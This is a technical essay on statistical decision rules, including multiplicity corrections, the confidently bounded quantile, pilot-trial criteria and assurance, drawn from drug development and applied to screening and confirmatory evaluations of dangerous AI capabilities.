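| True rates | Claims that would be false | Scores that rule this out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither above 10% | Virology is above 10%; hacking is above 10% | 9 or more on either |
| Only virology above 10% | Hacking is above 10% | 8 or more on hacking |
| Only hacking above 10% | Virology is above 10% | 8 or more on virology |
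| Both above 10% | None | No test needed |

Suppose the model scores nine on virology and eight on hacking. These scores rule out the first three rows, so the evaluator can claim that both rates exceed 10%. An ordinary Bonferroni correction for two tests would require nine successes for each capability, so the evaluator could flag only virology. The partition therefore makes it easier to flag a second capability.

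Partitioning gives the evaluator a fuller account of a model that has already been flagged, but it does not make the first capability easier to flag. If the model scores eight on both, the evaluator can't rule out "neither" with this test and has no statistical basis for a go. With ten capabilities, a partition built on Bonferroni tests amounts to Holm's procedure, which works through the results from the highest score down. The first capability still needs 11 successes, the next six need ten each, the next two need nine each, and the last needs eight.

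Sun and colleagues also divide the "both" region by whether one benefit exceeds the other by a margin that clinicians choose in advance. If it does, the sponsor makes the stronger outcome the main one in the next trial. If the data do not show such a difference, the sponsor may combine the two outcomes into one score. Evaluators who can run only one laboratory trial could use the first part of this rule to choose which capability to study. Combining scores is riskier for them, because low rates can offset a high one. If one capability has a rate of 30% and nine have rates of 5%, the average is 7.5%, which is below the concern rate.

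These methods use *directed* confidence sets, which statisticians design for the claim they hope to make. Hsu and Berger (1998), in *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, call a set directed towards a region if, whatever the data, it either lies entirely inside that region or contains all of it. The set therefore either establishes the claim or rules out none of the values that would make it true.

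Hsu and Berger use such sets to test several doses of a drug without any correction. They test the highest dose first and move to the next one down only if the result is positive. The researcher must fix this order in advance. A false claim can then arise only if the first ineffective dose in the sequence tests positive, which has at most a 5% chance.

This could suit an evaluation with several difficulty levels, tested from easiest to hardest, since a model that fails easy tasks will probably fail hard ones too. But it would be dangerous for unrelated capabilities. If the evaluator tested virology before hacking and the model did poorly at virology, the evaluator would have to stop there and could not consider the hacking score, even if it was alarming.

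### Which mistake the correction should prevent

When an evaluator tests whether capabilities exceed the concern rate, false positives lead to false goes. Bonferroni and similar corrections limit false positives, which protects the evaluation budget, but they make a false no-go, usually the more serious mistake, more likely.

Drug regulators take a similar view of side effects. The EMEA guidance calls a correction "counterproductive" when researchers run many tests to flag possible risks from a drug. The FDA's guidance on trial statistics says corrections are appropriate for tests of safety outcomes, but that missing a real effect is usually the greater concern. Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections in studies of harmful uplift because strict ones can hide real risks. Critics raised the same objection to OpenAI's correction in a 2024 biology trial. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend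 reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals.

Leaving out the correction also does less harm than the 35% false-flag rate suggests, because that figure assumes that all ten capabilities are exactly at the concern rate. If all ten had rates of 5%, the uncorrected rule would produce a false go in 0.7% of evaluations. The extra false goes come mostly from models close to the concern rate, which evaluators have good reason to examine further. The case for correcting each flag in a screening evaluation is therefore weak, provided that the confirmatory evaluation checks the result before anyone treats the capability as established.

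Claims of absence are different, because a false positive there means wrongly declaring a dangerous capability absent. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni corrections and less strict Simes corrections for evaluators who test several capabilities at once. If an evaluator plans to skip the confirmatory evaluation for each capability that looks absent, a correction guards against skipping even one that was needed. It also requires more runs. Showing that one rate is below 10% takes 29 failures in a row without a correction and 51 with a Bonferroni correction for ten capabilities.

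An evaluator who will accept a no-go only after showing that all ten rates are below 10% does not need a correction. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) gives the reasoning for such rules. If any rate is really at or above 10%, the overall conclusion can be wrong only if the test of that rate wrongly rejects, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) applies the same distinction to online experiments, where a claim that at least one metric improved needs a correction but a claim that every metric stayed within its acceptable limit does not.

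This rule gives strong protection against a false no-go but leads to many false goes. With 40 runs on each of ten capabilities, a model gets a no-go only if it fails all 400 runs. If its success rate on one capability is 10%, the chance of this is at most 1.5%. But a model with a success rate of only 1% on every capability would get a no-go just 1.8% of the time, so nearly all such models would go on to a confirmatory evaluation. To clear them without weakening the protection, the evaluator would need far more than 40 runs per capability.

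## Choosing the sample size: power and the bounded quantile

After a go decision, the evaluator must choose the size of the confirmatory evaluation. With too few runs or participants, it can easily miss a capability that the screening evaluation was right to flag, and the developer may then find the negative result reassuring. Researchers normally choose the size with a power calculation, which requires an assumption about the true effect. They often base that assumption on the earlier study's estimate, so if that estimate was too high by chance, they make the next study too small.

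### The power formula

For a trial that compares the averages of two equal groups, the usual formula is

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² (σ/Δ)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, Δ is the true difference between the two averages, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much people in the same group differ. The two z values come from the normal curve, with z₁ = 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power.

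The estimated difference has a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of σ√(2/n). To be significant, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the estimates would fall below that threshold, so only half of trials would reach significance. For 80% of trials to reach it, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

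Because Δ is squared, doubling the assumed difference cuts the trial to a quarter of the size. Jia and Lynn (2015), in *A sample size planning approach*, warn that researchers can end up looking for a difference that justifies the number of patients they can afford. The chosen difference is then often too large. A developer that pays for its own confirmatory evaluation would face the same temptation.

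Even without that temptation, according to Sun and colleagues, drug companies seem to put the earlier study's estimates into the formula as if they were true. Their main example is EXPEDITION3, a Phase 3 trial of the Alzheimer's drug solanezumab. In the protocol, the trial's designers drew on two earlier trials and assumed that the drug would slow patients' decline by 2 points on a cognitive scale and by 1.5 points on a scale of daily activities, such as shopping and managing money. On those assumptions, 1,050 patients in each arm (drug and placebo) would give 97% power for the first outcome and 84% for the second.

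The observed differences were 0.8 and 1.0, where positive values favour the drug. The trial failed because the 95% interval for the cognitive scale, its primary outcome, ran from −0.14 to 1.73 and so included zero. The width of that interval implies that the trial had about 39% power, not 97%, to detect a true cognitive difference of 0.8.

Sun and colleagues note that Phase 3 trials typically have a planned power of 80%, 90% or more, yet only about half succeed. They say companies respond by marking down the calculated power "off-the-books", and they want to replace this habit with an explicit calculation.

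### Tukey's allowance

The calculation goes back to the statistician John Tukey, whose manuscript on multiple comparisons circulated in mimeograph from 1953. Benjamini and Braun (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons*, report that he clearly preferred confidence intervals to significance tests where researchers could use them. His method for planning studies around intervals was the "confidently bounded allowance". The *allowance* is the margin between an estimate and its confidence limit, and the researcher picks a sample size that makes it likely both that the interval will contain the true value and that the allowance will be small enough to be useful.

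SAS's *The POWER Procedure* describes a similar calculation, in which the user enters a target for half the width of the interval and the desired probability of meeting it. By default, that probability is conditional on the interval capturing the true average, so a narrow interval that misses the true average does not count as a success. Hsu later proposed the same idea, "correct and useful" inference, for studies with several treatments.

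Tukey's method combines the two requirements with the Bonferroni inequality. If an interval has a 5% chance of missing the truth and a 20% chance of being too wide, it meets both requirements at least 75% of the time. Sun and colleagues instead multiply a probability by a conditional probability, which gives 76%. Their larger change is to apply the two requirements to two different studies.

### How the bounded quantile works

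The *confidently bounded quantile*, or CBQ, takes three steps.

1. Compute a lower confidence bound L for the effect from the first study, usually at 95% confidence.
2. Simulate the second study many times at its planned size, as if the true effect were exactly L. Sun and colleagues use 10,000 simulated trials.
3. Find the value that 80% of the simulated estimates exceed. This low quantile is the CBQ.

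For a comparison of two averages, the simulation is unnecessary, because the estimates follow a normal curve centred on L. The quantile is

CBQ = L − 0.84 σ√(2/n)

where n is now the number of patients per arm in the second study. If the CBQ is above zero, the sponsor goes ahead. If it is below zero, the sponsor can plan a larger trial, look for ways to make the outcome less variable, or stop.

The first step lowers the effect to allow for uncertainty in the first study, and the third lowers the forecast to allow for chance variation in the second study. The lower bound is at or below the true effect in 95% of first studies. In those cases, the true effect is at least as large as the simulated one, so the second study's estimate exceeds the CBQ with at least 80% probability. The probability of both is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, which Sun and colleagues call the "success confidence".

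The 76% is a minimum, and the actual probability is usually much higher. The true effect is usually well above its lower bound, so the second estimate usually exceeds the CBQ by a wide margin. If the two studies are the same size and the second is always run after the first, the second estimate exceeds the CBQ in about 96% of cases.

### Solanezumab reworked

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method by treating EXPEDITION3 as the first study. In that trial, 2,129 patients received the drug or a placebo every four weeks for 76 weeks. The trial failed on the cognitive scale, but the drug group's daily-activities score fell by 6.17 points over 80 weeks, compared with 7.17 in the placebo group, a difference of 1.0 point (95% interval 0.17 to 1.83). They ask whether a new trial with daily activities as its main outcome would confirm this benefit.

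The answer depends on how much patients vary. Sun and colleagues divide the variation into three components, using a model from *Counterfactual Uncertainty Quantification of Factual Estimand of Efficacy* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same statisticians. The components are differences in patients' true condition before treatment, differences in how they progress once it starts, and measurement error, which arises because patients can have good or bad days and raters differ.

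The first measurement is the starting condition plus a measurement error. The last is the starting condition plus the progress and another error. Subtracting the first from the last leaves the progress and both errors. The variances (squared standard deviations) in EXPEDITION3 were 64.6 at the start, 135.4 at week 80 and 92.4 for the change between them. If the starting condition, progress and errors are independent, these three figures are enough to work out the variance of each.

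| Component | Variance | Times it counts in the change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | 53.8 | 0 |
| Progress during the trial | 70.8 | 1 |
| Measurement error | 10.8 | 2 |

A sponsor can use this breakdown to decide what to improve. Choosing patients with similar starting conditions barely helps, because the starting condition cancels out of the change score. In two trials of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, a narrower entry range came with a lower standard deviation of starting blood-sugar levels (0.8 to 0.9, down from 1.3), but the standard deviation of the change stayed at about 1.0. Better raters would help somewhat, since removing all measurement error from the daily-activities score would lower the variance of the change from 92.4 to 70.8 and let a trial reach the same precision with about a quarter fewer patients. Most of the variation comes from differences in how patients progress,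 which a sponsor might reduce by enrolling only patients who have the drug's biological target.

The breakdown does not affect the CBQ. Sun and colleagues started from a variance of 92.4 for the change, and the progress variance plus twice the error variance adds up to the same total. The σ in the formula is the square root of that total, 9.61.

Sun and colleagues first calculate the lower bound as 1.0 − 1.645 × 0.32 and report 0.26, but that expression equals 0.47. A bound of 0.26 requires a standard error of 0.45, which is 0.32 multiplied by √2. The printed 0.32 is presumably the standard error for one arm, but the calculation needs the standard error of the difference between two arms. The trial's published interval supports this reading, since it implies a standard error of 0.42 and a lower bound of 0.30, much closer to 0.26 than to 0.47.

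With 1,000 patients per arm in the new trial, the CBQ is 0.26 − 0.84 × 9.61 × √(2/1,000), or about −0.1, as the paper reports. For 2,000 per arm, the paper reports a CBQ of 0.1 and suggests that the larger trial might succeed, but the same formula gives 0.26 − 0.256, or roughly zero. The CBQ reaches 0.1 only with a little over 5,000 patients per arm.

Sun and colleagues say that the negative quantile is consistent with EXPEDITION3's failure in 2016. This is weak support for the method, because the trial failed on the cognitive scale while the forecast was about daily activities, and because the forecast used data from that same trial. A proper test would compare forecasts from many first studies with the results of the separate studies that followed.

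### A positive estimate is easy to get

A CBQ above zero means only that the second trial's estimate will probably be above zero. Even a drug with no effect has a 50% chance of an estimate above zero. Regulators and doctors expect a statistically significant result, which is much harder to get.

Suppose the true effect is 0.26 and the new trial has 2,000 patients per arm, the size at which the CBQ is about zero. The estimate will be positive in 80% of such trials but significant in only about 13%. To have an 80% chance of significance, the sponsor needs a CBQ that exceeds 1.96 standard errors, not just zero. Written out, that condition is

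L − 0.84 σ√(2/n) ≥ 1.96 σ√(2/n)

Solving it for n gives the ordinary power formula with the lower bound L in place of Δ. A CBQ with a significance requirement is therefore a power calculation for an effect discounted from Δ to L, and this discount is what protects the sponsor.

That protection requires about fifteen times as many patients. The formula gives about 1,450 per arm if the sponsor uses the estimate of 1.0, and roughly 22,000 with the 95% lower bound. No sponsor is likely to run such a large trial for a benefit of a quarter of a point. Sun and colleagues let the user choose both confidence levels, and discounting the estimate less gives a smaller sample size.

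| Confidence level of the first bound | Assumed effect | Patients per arm for 80% power | Guaranteed success confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the estimate itself) | 1.00 | 1,450 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.62 | 3,800 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.42 | 8,100 | 72% |
| 95% | 0.26 | 22,000 | 76% |

Going from 90% to 95% adds four percentage points to the guarantee but requires nearly 14,000 more patients in each arm, so a sponsor would need a strong reason to prefer the stricter bound.

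*Decision Making in Drug Development via Inference on Power* (Johnson, 2020) had already used a different approach to reach much the same calculation. It treats the power of the next trial as an unknown quantity that researchers can estimate and put confidence limits on. Since power rises with the true effect, a lower confidence limit for the effect can be converted into one for power. For a new solanezumab trial with 1,450 patients per arm, the estimated power is 80%, but the 95% lower limit is only 11% and the upper limit is close to 100%. The first trial therefore provides very little information about whether the second would succeed, which the 80% estimate alone doesn't show.

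Johnson's main objection to single figures is that they make unequal programmes look equally good. Two drugs may each have an estimated power of 80%, one after a large Phase 2 trial and the other after a tiny one. A sponsor who compares only the estimates will be indifferent between them and may unknowingly take on considerable risk. Johnson also objects to the Bayesian "probability of success", one of several other ways to discount an early result, because it too is a single figure.

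Significance may not be enough either. Jia and Lynn calculate that a trial with 80% power to detect a certain difference has only a 29% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the true difference is at least half that size. Raising that chance to 80% takes four times as many patients. A test of whether a capability rate exceeds the concern rate already includes such a threshold, unlike a test of whether a model gives people any help at all.

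### Only promising results lead to a second study

The 95% in the success confidence has a more serious weakness. Sun and colleagues justify it by imagining a long series of first studies of different drugs, in which about 5% of the lower bounds will be above the true effect. That is correct for the whole series, but a sponsor runs a second trial only for the drugs whose first results look good. A bound that is too high makes a drug look good, so among the drugs that get a second trial, more than 5% of the bounds will be too high.

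If a drug has no effect, the lower bound on its effect will still be above zero in 5% of first studies. If the sponsor runs a second trial only when this happens, the bound is above the true effect in every study that leads to one, even though it is correct in 95% of all first studies of such drugs.

With EXPEDITION3's standard error of 0.45, the estimated effect has to exceed 0.74 for the lower bound to be positive. Useless drugs that pass this test have an average estimated effect of 0.93, and about a quarter of them have one of 1.0 or more. Solanezumab's 1.0 is therefore the kind of result we would expect from a useless drug that had passed. This doesn't show that solanezumab was useless, since a drug with a real effect of 1.0 would produce the same result far more often. But a 95% bound loses its guarantee once the sponsor looks only at the successes.

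Choosing among outcomes adds to the problem. Daily activities was a secondary outcome in EXPEDITION3 and attracted attention because it did better than the primary one. Benjamini and Braun recount that Tukey raised this issue in 1977, when he had yet to see anyone explicitly recognise, in a Bayesian analysis of a clinical trial, that the numbers were "the most favorable out of k". Sun and colleagues drew on seven outcome measures from EXPEDITION3, and their CBQ calculation does not adjust for this selection either. A Bonferroni correction for two outcomes reduces the lower bound from 0.26 to 0.12, and a correction for four puts it slightly below zero.

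The same thing happens in screening evaluations. Suppose evaluators carry out 1,000 of them, each with 40 runs and a concern rate of 10%, and proceed to a confirmatory evaluation whenever the 95% lower bound exceeds 10%, which takes eight successes. The capability rate is exactly 10% in 800 of the screening evaluations and 20% in the other 200. On average, about 34 of the first group and 113 of the second will lead to a confirmatory evaluation. Of the 1,000 bounds, 42 will be higher than the true capability rate, which is within the 5% that a 95% bound allows. But all 42 will be among the 146 or so that lead to a confirmatory evaluation, so 29% of the bounds that evaluators use to plan one will be too high.

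This matters little if most of the models that pass have rates well above the threshold, because few of the bounds will then be wrong. But if evaluators screen many models and tasks and very few of the capabilities are present, most of the bounds they act on could be wrong.

Evaluators can correct for selection by asking how surprising a score would be among evaluations that passed, instead of among all evaluations. Suppose passing requires at least eight successes in 40 runs, and a model gets 12. The ordinary lower bound on its capability rate is 18.3%. This bound excludes a rate of 15% because a model with that rate would score 12 or more only 1.2% of the time. But such a model would pass 24% of the time, and about one in twenty of its passing scores would be 12 or more. The corrected lower bound is therefore about 15%. For a score of exactly eight, the corrected bound is zero, because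 every passing evaluation has at least eight successes, so the score provides no evidence beyond the pass itself.

The confirmatory evaluation doesn't need this correction if the evaluator analyses the new runs separately. If the evaluator pools them with the screening runs, the luck that got the model through screening will also raise the final estimate.

### Twelve successes in forty runs

An evaluator can use the same reasoning to plan a confirmatory evaluation of one capability rate. Suppose the concern rate is 10%, the model has succeeded in 12 of 40 screening runs, and the confirmatory evaluation will repeat the task under the same conditions. The evaluator must choose enough runs to have an 80% chance of showing, at the one-sided 5% level, that the model's success rate is above 10%.

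The formula differs slightly from the one for averages because the variance of a yes/no outcome depends on its rate. With a concern rate p₀ and an assumed capability rate p₁, it is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

If the task and set-up stay the same, the evaluator can make the estimate more precise only by adding runs, because there is no separate σ to reduce.

If the evaluator takes the observed rate of 30% as the true rate, the formula gives 20 runs. With the lower bound of 18.3%, it gives 98. Both figures are somewhat too low because they rely on a normal approximation, which is less accurate for such small samples. Exact binomial calculations give 25 runs for the observed rate, with at least six successes needed for significance, and 109 runs for the lower bound, with at least 17 successes needed.

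| Confirmatory runs | Successes needed | Chance of success at a 30% rate | Chance of success at an 18.3% rate | CBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 81% | 30% | 3 of 25 (12.0%) |
| 40 | 8 | 94% | 45% | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| 109 | 17 | over 99.9% | 80% | 17 of 109 (15.6%) |

The 25-run evaluation is risky because, if the true rate is 18.3%, nearly twice the concern rate, it has a 70% chance of ending without a significant result. Someone who read that as a failure to confirm the screening result would be reassured about a model that should worry them. If the evaluation is automated, avoiding this mistake is usually worth the extra 84 runs.

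The last column shows why a CBQ above the concern rate isn't enough. It gives the number of successes that a model with an 18.3% rate has at least an 80% chance of reaching, and in all three rows that number is more than 10% of the runs. But five successes in 40 runs has a p-value of 0.37 against a rate of 10%. Applied literally, the rule would even allow a confirmatory evaluation of eight runs, because a model with an 18.3% rate has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, and one in eight is 12.5%. Yet one success in eight runs shows only that the rate is above about 0.6%. Evaluators who use a CBQ should therefore require it to reach the number of successes that would be significant, as 17 of 109 does.

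The size of the screening evaluation also affects how many confirmatory runs are needed. Scores of 3 in 10, 12 in 40 and 30 in 100 all give an estimate of 30%, so an evaluator who relies on the estimate would plan the same confirmatory evaluation after each. But the lower bounds are 8.7%, 18.3% and 22.5%. After 3 in 10, no number of runs is enough, because a model at the lower bound is below the concern rate. After 12 in 40, the approximate formula gives 98 runs, and after 30 in 100 it gives 46. Sixty more screening runs thus save about fifty confirmatory ones, which is well worth it if each confirmatory run costs much more than a screening run. Johnson recommends first deciding what the sponsor wants to be able to say about the power of Phase 3, then working back to the size of Phase 2.

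The discount becomes unworkable when it brings the rate close to the threshold. A score of 8 in 40 has a lower bound of 10.4%, and distinguishing that rate from the 10% threshold would take tens of thousands of runs. Correcting for selection lowers the bound for 12 in 40 to about 15%, which raises the required number of runs from about 100 to about 250.

An unaffordable sample size is a reason for a drug sponsor to stop, and Sun and colleagues intend the CBQ to be used that way. An AI evaluator should be much more careful about using it to decide whether to proceed. After 6 successes in 40 runs, the lower bound is 6.7%, so the CBQ rule leads to a no-go however many confirmatory runs the evaluator can afford, even though the capability rate could be as high as 27.5%. The discount reduces the risk of a false no-go from an undersized confirmatory evaluation only once the evaluator has decided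 to run one, and it raises the risk of a false no-go if the evaluator uses it to make that decision.

The evaluator can also plan without the screening estimate by choosing a capability rate that it would be unwilling to miss. If that rate is 20%, the approximate formula gives about 70 runs, whether the model succeeded 6, 8 or 12 times in the screening evaluation. The evaluator can therefore fix the number of runs before anyone has seen a result.

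## What drug trials show about go/no-go rules

Drug developers have made go/no-go decisions for decades, and Sun and colleagues want new rules because the record is poor. They cite a 2014 study in which about 40% of drugs moved from Phase 2 to Phase 3, the lowest rate of any step in development, and a 2011 study in which about 50% succeeded in Phase 3.

Newer figures are worse for Phase 2 and similar for Phase 3. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, 28% of drug programmes in Phase 2 succeeded between 2014 and 2023, as did 55% of those in Phase 3. A drug entering Phase 1 had a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* attributes a later rise in productivity to more Phase 3 successes, and IQVIA (2026) reports that success rates are holding steady. Other counts differ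 a good deal. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) quotes FDA figures of about 33% for Phase 2, close to Norstella's, but only 25% to 30% for Phase 3.

These rates can't show whether any statistical rule is at fault, or which one. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), the report behind Norstella's figures, says "countless factors" influence a programme's success, including competitors and dealings with regulators. Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, which affected up to a third of the trials they terminated in Phases 1 and 2 from 2005 to 2010, according to *Pharmaceutical Probability of Success*.

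Even if every decision were purely statistical, the Phase 2 and Phase 3 success rates would not be enough to judge the Phase 2 rule. Suppose Phase 3 trials have 90% power for drugs that work and a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't. A 55% success rate then implies that 60% of the drugs entering Phase 3 work. If 28 of every 100 drugs pass Phase 2, about 17 of those work and 11 do not. If 20 of the original 100 worked, the Phase 2 rule passed 84% of them, but if 40 worked, it passed only 42% and rejected 23 drugs that work. Telling these cases apart would require testing some of the rejected drugs again. Similarly, an AI evaluator who wants to know how often a screening rule produces a false no-go would have to run the confirmatory evaluation on some models that got a no-go.

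### Lower confidence levels for pilot trials

Researchers often run a pilot trial, a small version of a planned trial, to find out whether the full trial is worth running. In *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials*, Lee, Whitehead and colleagues (2014) argue that the usual 5% significance level is too strict for pilots. A false positive in a definitive trial can put an ineffective treatment into use, whereas in a pilot it mainly leads the funder to pay for an unnecessary trial. They cite statisticians who would allow a one-sided error rate of 20% in Phase 2 trials and up to 25% in pilots.

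Six successes in 40 runs give a p-value of 0.206 against a 10% concern rate, which would just miss the 20% cut-off but meet the 25% one. If an evaluator borrowed one of these conventions, the choice between them would therefore determine the decision.

Lee and colleagues prefer to report confidence intervals at lower levels, such as 85% or 75%, and compare them with the smallest difference that matters to patients. As an example, they treat the first 40 patients in a trial of special clinics for leg ulcers as a pilot. Of these, 31 had complete data after three months, and the clinic patients scored 12.8 points higher on a 100-point scale of general health. The smallest difference that mattered was 5 points.

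| Confidence level | What the interval for the difference shows |
|---|---|
| 95% | Includes both 0 and 5 points, so it is inconclusive |
| 90% and 80% | Excludes 0 but includes 5 points |
| 75% | Lies at or above 5 points |

A researcher who used a 10% significance level would have gone ahead, since the p-value was 0.065. In the full trial, the difference after twelve months was only 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 10.8. The pilot result may have been luck, or the clinics may have helped only for a few months. We can't tell which, because the follow-up time changed along with the number of patients. An AI evaluator would face the same difficulty if a model did well on a quiz and then gave no measurable help in a laboratory.

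Cocks and Torgerson, in *Sample size calculations for pilot randomized trials* (2013), use a one-sided 80% confidence interval to choose the size of the pilot, and conclude that it should have at least 9% as many participants as the main trial. They reason that if the pilot shows no difference, its interval should exclude the difference that the main trial is designed to detect. A one-sided 80% bound lies 0.84 standard errors from the estimate, so that difference has to equal at least 0.84 standard errors in the pilot. In a main trial with 80% power, it equals 2.80 standard errors. Sample size is proportional to the square of the number of standard errors, and (0.84/2.80)² is 0.09.

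A pilot of this minimum size leads to a no-go only if the estimated difference is zero or negative. It therefore rejects 20% of treatments that have the full target effect and passes half of those that have no effect. This rule is lenient by the standards of drug development, since it requires evidence against an effect before a no-go. An evaluator needs this kind of protection when a false no-go is the worse mistake.

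### Requiring a minimum estimate

A large trial can find a statistically significant benefit that is too small to matter. *Beyond p-values* (Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander, 2016) therefore proposes a *dual-criterion design*, in which the decision is "go" only if the result is significant and the estimated effect reaches a minimum that clinicians have chosen in advance.

Their example measures the rate at which cancer patients get worse or die. The *hazard ratio* is this rate in patients who take the drug divided by the rate in patients who do not, so a ratio of 0.75 means a 25% reduction. A conventional trial with 90% power to detect that reduction needs 508 cases of progression or death. But with that many cases, an estimated reduction of only 16% is significant at the one-sided 2.5% level. If clinicians want an estimated reduction of at least 20%, 309 cases are enough to make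 any such estimate significant.

With the smaller trial, the chance of a go when the true reduction is 25% falls from 90% to about 71%, because the estimate now has to reach 20% instead of 16%. If the true reduction is exactly 20%, the chance is about 50% however many patients are added, because the estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the true value. Roychoudhury and colleagues consider this appropriate, because there is no reason to favour either decision when a drug's effect is exactly at the minimum.

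When only one criterion is met, the result is inconclusive, and the sponsor looks at other evidence, such as side effects. In a lung-cancer trial that used the method, a go required an estimated hazard ratio of 0.7 or less and a one-sided p-value below 0.1. The minimum was 52 cases, but the designers planned for 70 to improve the chance of a go for better drugs. That chance was 74% if the true hazard ratio was 0.6 and 92% if it was 0.5. The chance of an inconclusive result was below 10% at every ratio they considered.

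An AI evaluator could use the concern rate as the minimum estimate and test for significance against some lower rate. A model exactly at the concern rate would then get a no-go about half the time, compared with about 95% of the time if the concern rate were the null hypothesis. The dual criterion was meant to make drug trials more demanding, but this version would make an AI screening evaluation more cautious about danger.

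### The case for significance tests

The *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a guideline for reporting pilot trials, recommends that researchers decide in advance on their criteria for going ahead with the main trial. In one of its examples, the investigators required at least half of the medical groups they contacted to take part and at least 70% of the recruited doctors to attend all three workshops. The guideline discourages significance tests of whether the treatment works, because pilots are too small for them.

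Lewis, Bromley and colleagues (2021), in *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs*, accept this objection for treatment effects but not for practical matters such as recruitment and adherence. An acceptable recruitment rate may be far above an unacceptable one, in which case a small sample can distinguish them. They also object to choosing the sample size only by the width of the confidence interval, because this doesn't specify how often the pilot may fail to identify a workable trial. Planning a test with a stated power sets that rate.

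The method uses two limits. For example, researchers might decide that a recruitment rate of 20% or less is unacceptable (red) and that 35% or more is good (green). They test the null hypothesis that the true rate is at most 20%, and choose a sample size that gives 80% power if it is 35%. This takes 56 people, and at least 17 of them must join for the result to be significant. An estimate between the limits is amber and means the trial needs changes, with larger changes if the result is not significant.

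The same table of sample sizes applies to a capability rate. If the concern rate is 10% and the evaluator is unwilling to miss a rate of 20%, they need 78 runs for 80% power, 109 for 90% and 135 for 95%. The corresponding numbers of successes are 13, 17 and 20. Forty runs give only 56% power, so an evaluator who started with these two rates would have known that the screening evaluation was weak before running it.

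Some researchers set thresholds without doing any such calculation. Wilson, Walwyn and colleagues (2019), in *A hypothesis test of feasibility for external pilot trials*, point out that a fixed threshold is mathematically a significance test with unknown error rates. Suppose a pilot leads to a go if at least 9 of 15 patients keep taking their treatment. The pilot will still lead to a go 30% of the time if the true adherence rate is a poor 50%, and to a no-go 13% of the time if it is a good 70%.

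A pilot trial with several criteria usually has to meet all of them, so each extra criterion raises the chance of a false no-go. With 80% power on each of five independent criteria, a workable trial has a 33% chance of passing all five. Wilson and colleagues propose replacing the separate thresholds with one test of whether the main trial would have enough power, given its likely recruitment, follow-up and adherence. In a screening evaluation where any one capability can trigger a go, each extra capability tested instead raises the chance of a false go.

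### A zone between go and stop

*Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (Thömmes, Sailer and colleagues, 2022) describes a Phase 2 cancer trial with a "consider" zone. The developers hoped for a hazard ratio of 0.68, and a ratio of 0.83 would be barely worthwhile. They chose the following rule for the estimated ratio.

| Estimated hazard ratio | Decision |
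|---|---|
| Below 0.72 | Go |
| 0.72 to 0.86 | Consider other evidence |
| 0.86 or above | Stop |

They set these limits so that a drug with the hoped-for effect would have only a 10% chance of a stop, and a barely worthwhile drug would have at most a 20% chance of a go. They also kept the chance of a result in the middle zone to 30% or less. The trial could be considerably smaller than one that had to end in go or stop, but a drug with the hoped-for effect would get an outright go only a little over 60% of the time, by a normal approximation.

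Part of this saving comes from not counting the wrong decisions people may make after a "consider" result. *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* works through a pilot that has to distinguish 70% adherence from 50%, with a 5% limit on false goes and a 10% limit on false stops. An ordinary two-outcome design needs a little over 50 patients. A three-outcome design appears to need only 42 if mistakes made after a borderline result are not counted. If they are counted, and people do no better than chance in borderline cases, the saving disappears. If the planners expect to be wrong in 20% of those cases but are actually guessing, the true rates of false goes and false stops are 9.4% and 18.8%.

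A middle zone can still be useful if people need room to weigh other information, but it requires a larger pilot. The pilot has to grow from 52 patients to 98 to keep the chance of an immediate go or stop at or below 40% when adherence is midway, at 60%. AI evaluators have an advantage because they can often run the same task more times after a borderline score instead of guessing.

*BOP2-DC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a Bayesian version of the three zones. A go requires a high probability that the drug beats a lower reference value, and at least a moderate probability that it reaches a clinically meaningful one. Meeting only one requirement leads to a "consider" decision, and meeting neither leads to a no-go. A computer searches for the probability cut-offs that give an effective drug the best chance of a go while keeping false goes and false no-goes below chosen limits. When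 a benefit on either of two outcomes would be enough, a go on one is sufficient to proceed, but an overall no-go requires a no-go on both. Evaluators who screen for several dangerous capabilities could combine their results in the same way.

### Assurance

The power of a Phase 3 trial depends on the drug's true effect, which nobody knows. *Assurance*, also called the probability of success, is the average of the power over all the effects the drug might have, with more weight on the more plausible ones. In symbols, it is

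assurance = ∫ power(θ) p(θ | data) dθ

where θ is the true effect and p(θ | data) is its probability distribution after Phase 2. That distribution also depends on a prior, which researchers can take from experts, from earlier studies or from a formula meant to carry little information.

Suppose a Phase 2 estimate, if exactly right, would give the Phase 3 trial 80% power. With a flat prior and normally distributed results, the assurance is 72% if Phase 2 was as large as Phase 3, 65% if it was a quarter of the size, and 57% if it was a twenty-fifth. If the estimate would instead give only 20% power, the assurance is 28%, 35% or 43% for the same three sizes. In both cases, the smaller the Phase 2 trial, the closer the assurance is to 50%.

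Assurance therefore moderates both good and bad results from the first study, whereas the CBQ always uses a pessimistic estimate from that study. If an AI evaluator used assurance, a weak result from a very small screening evaluation would not push the forecast close to zero.

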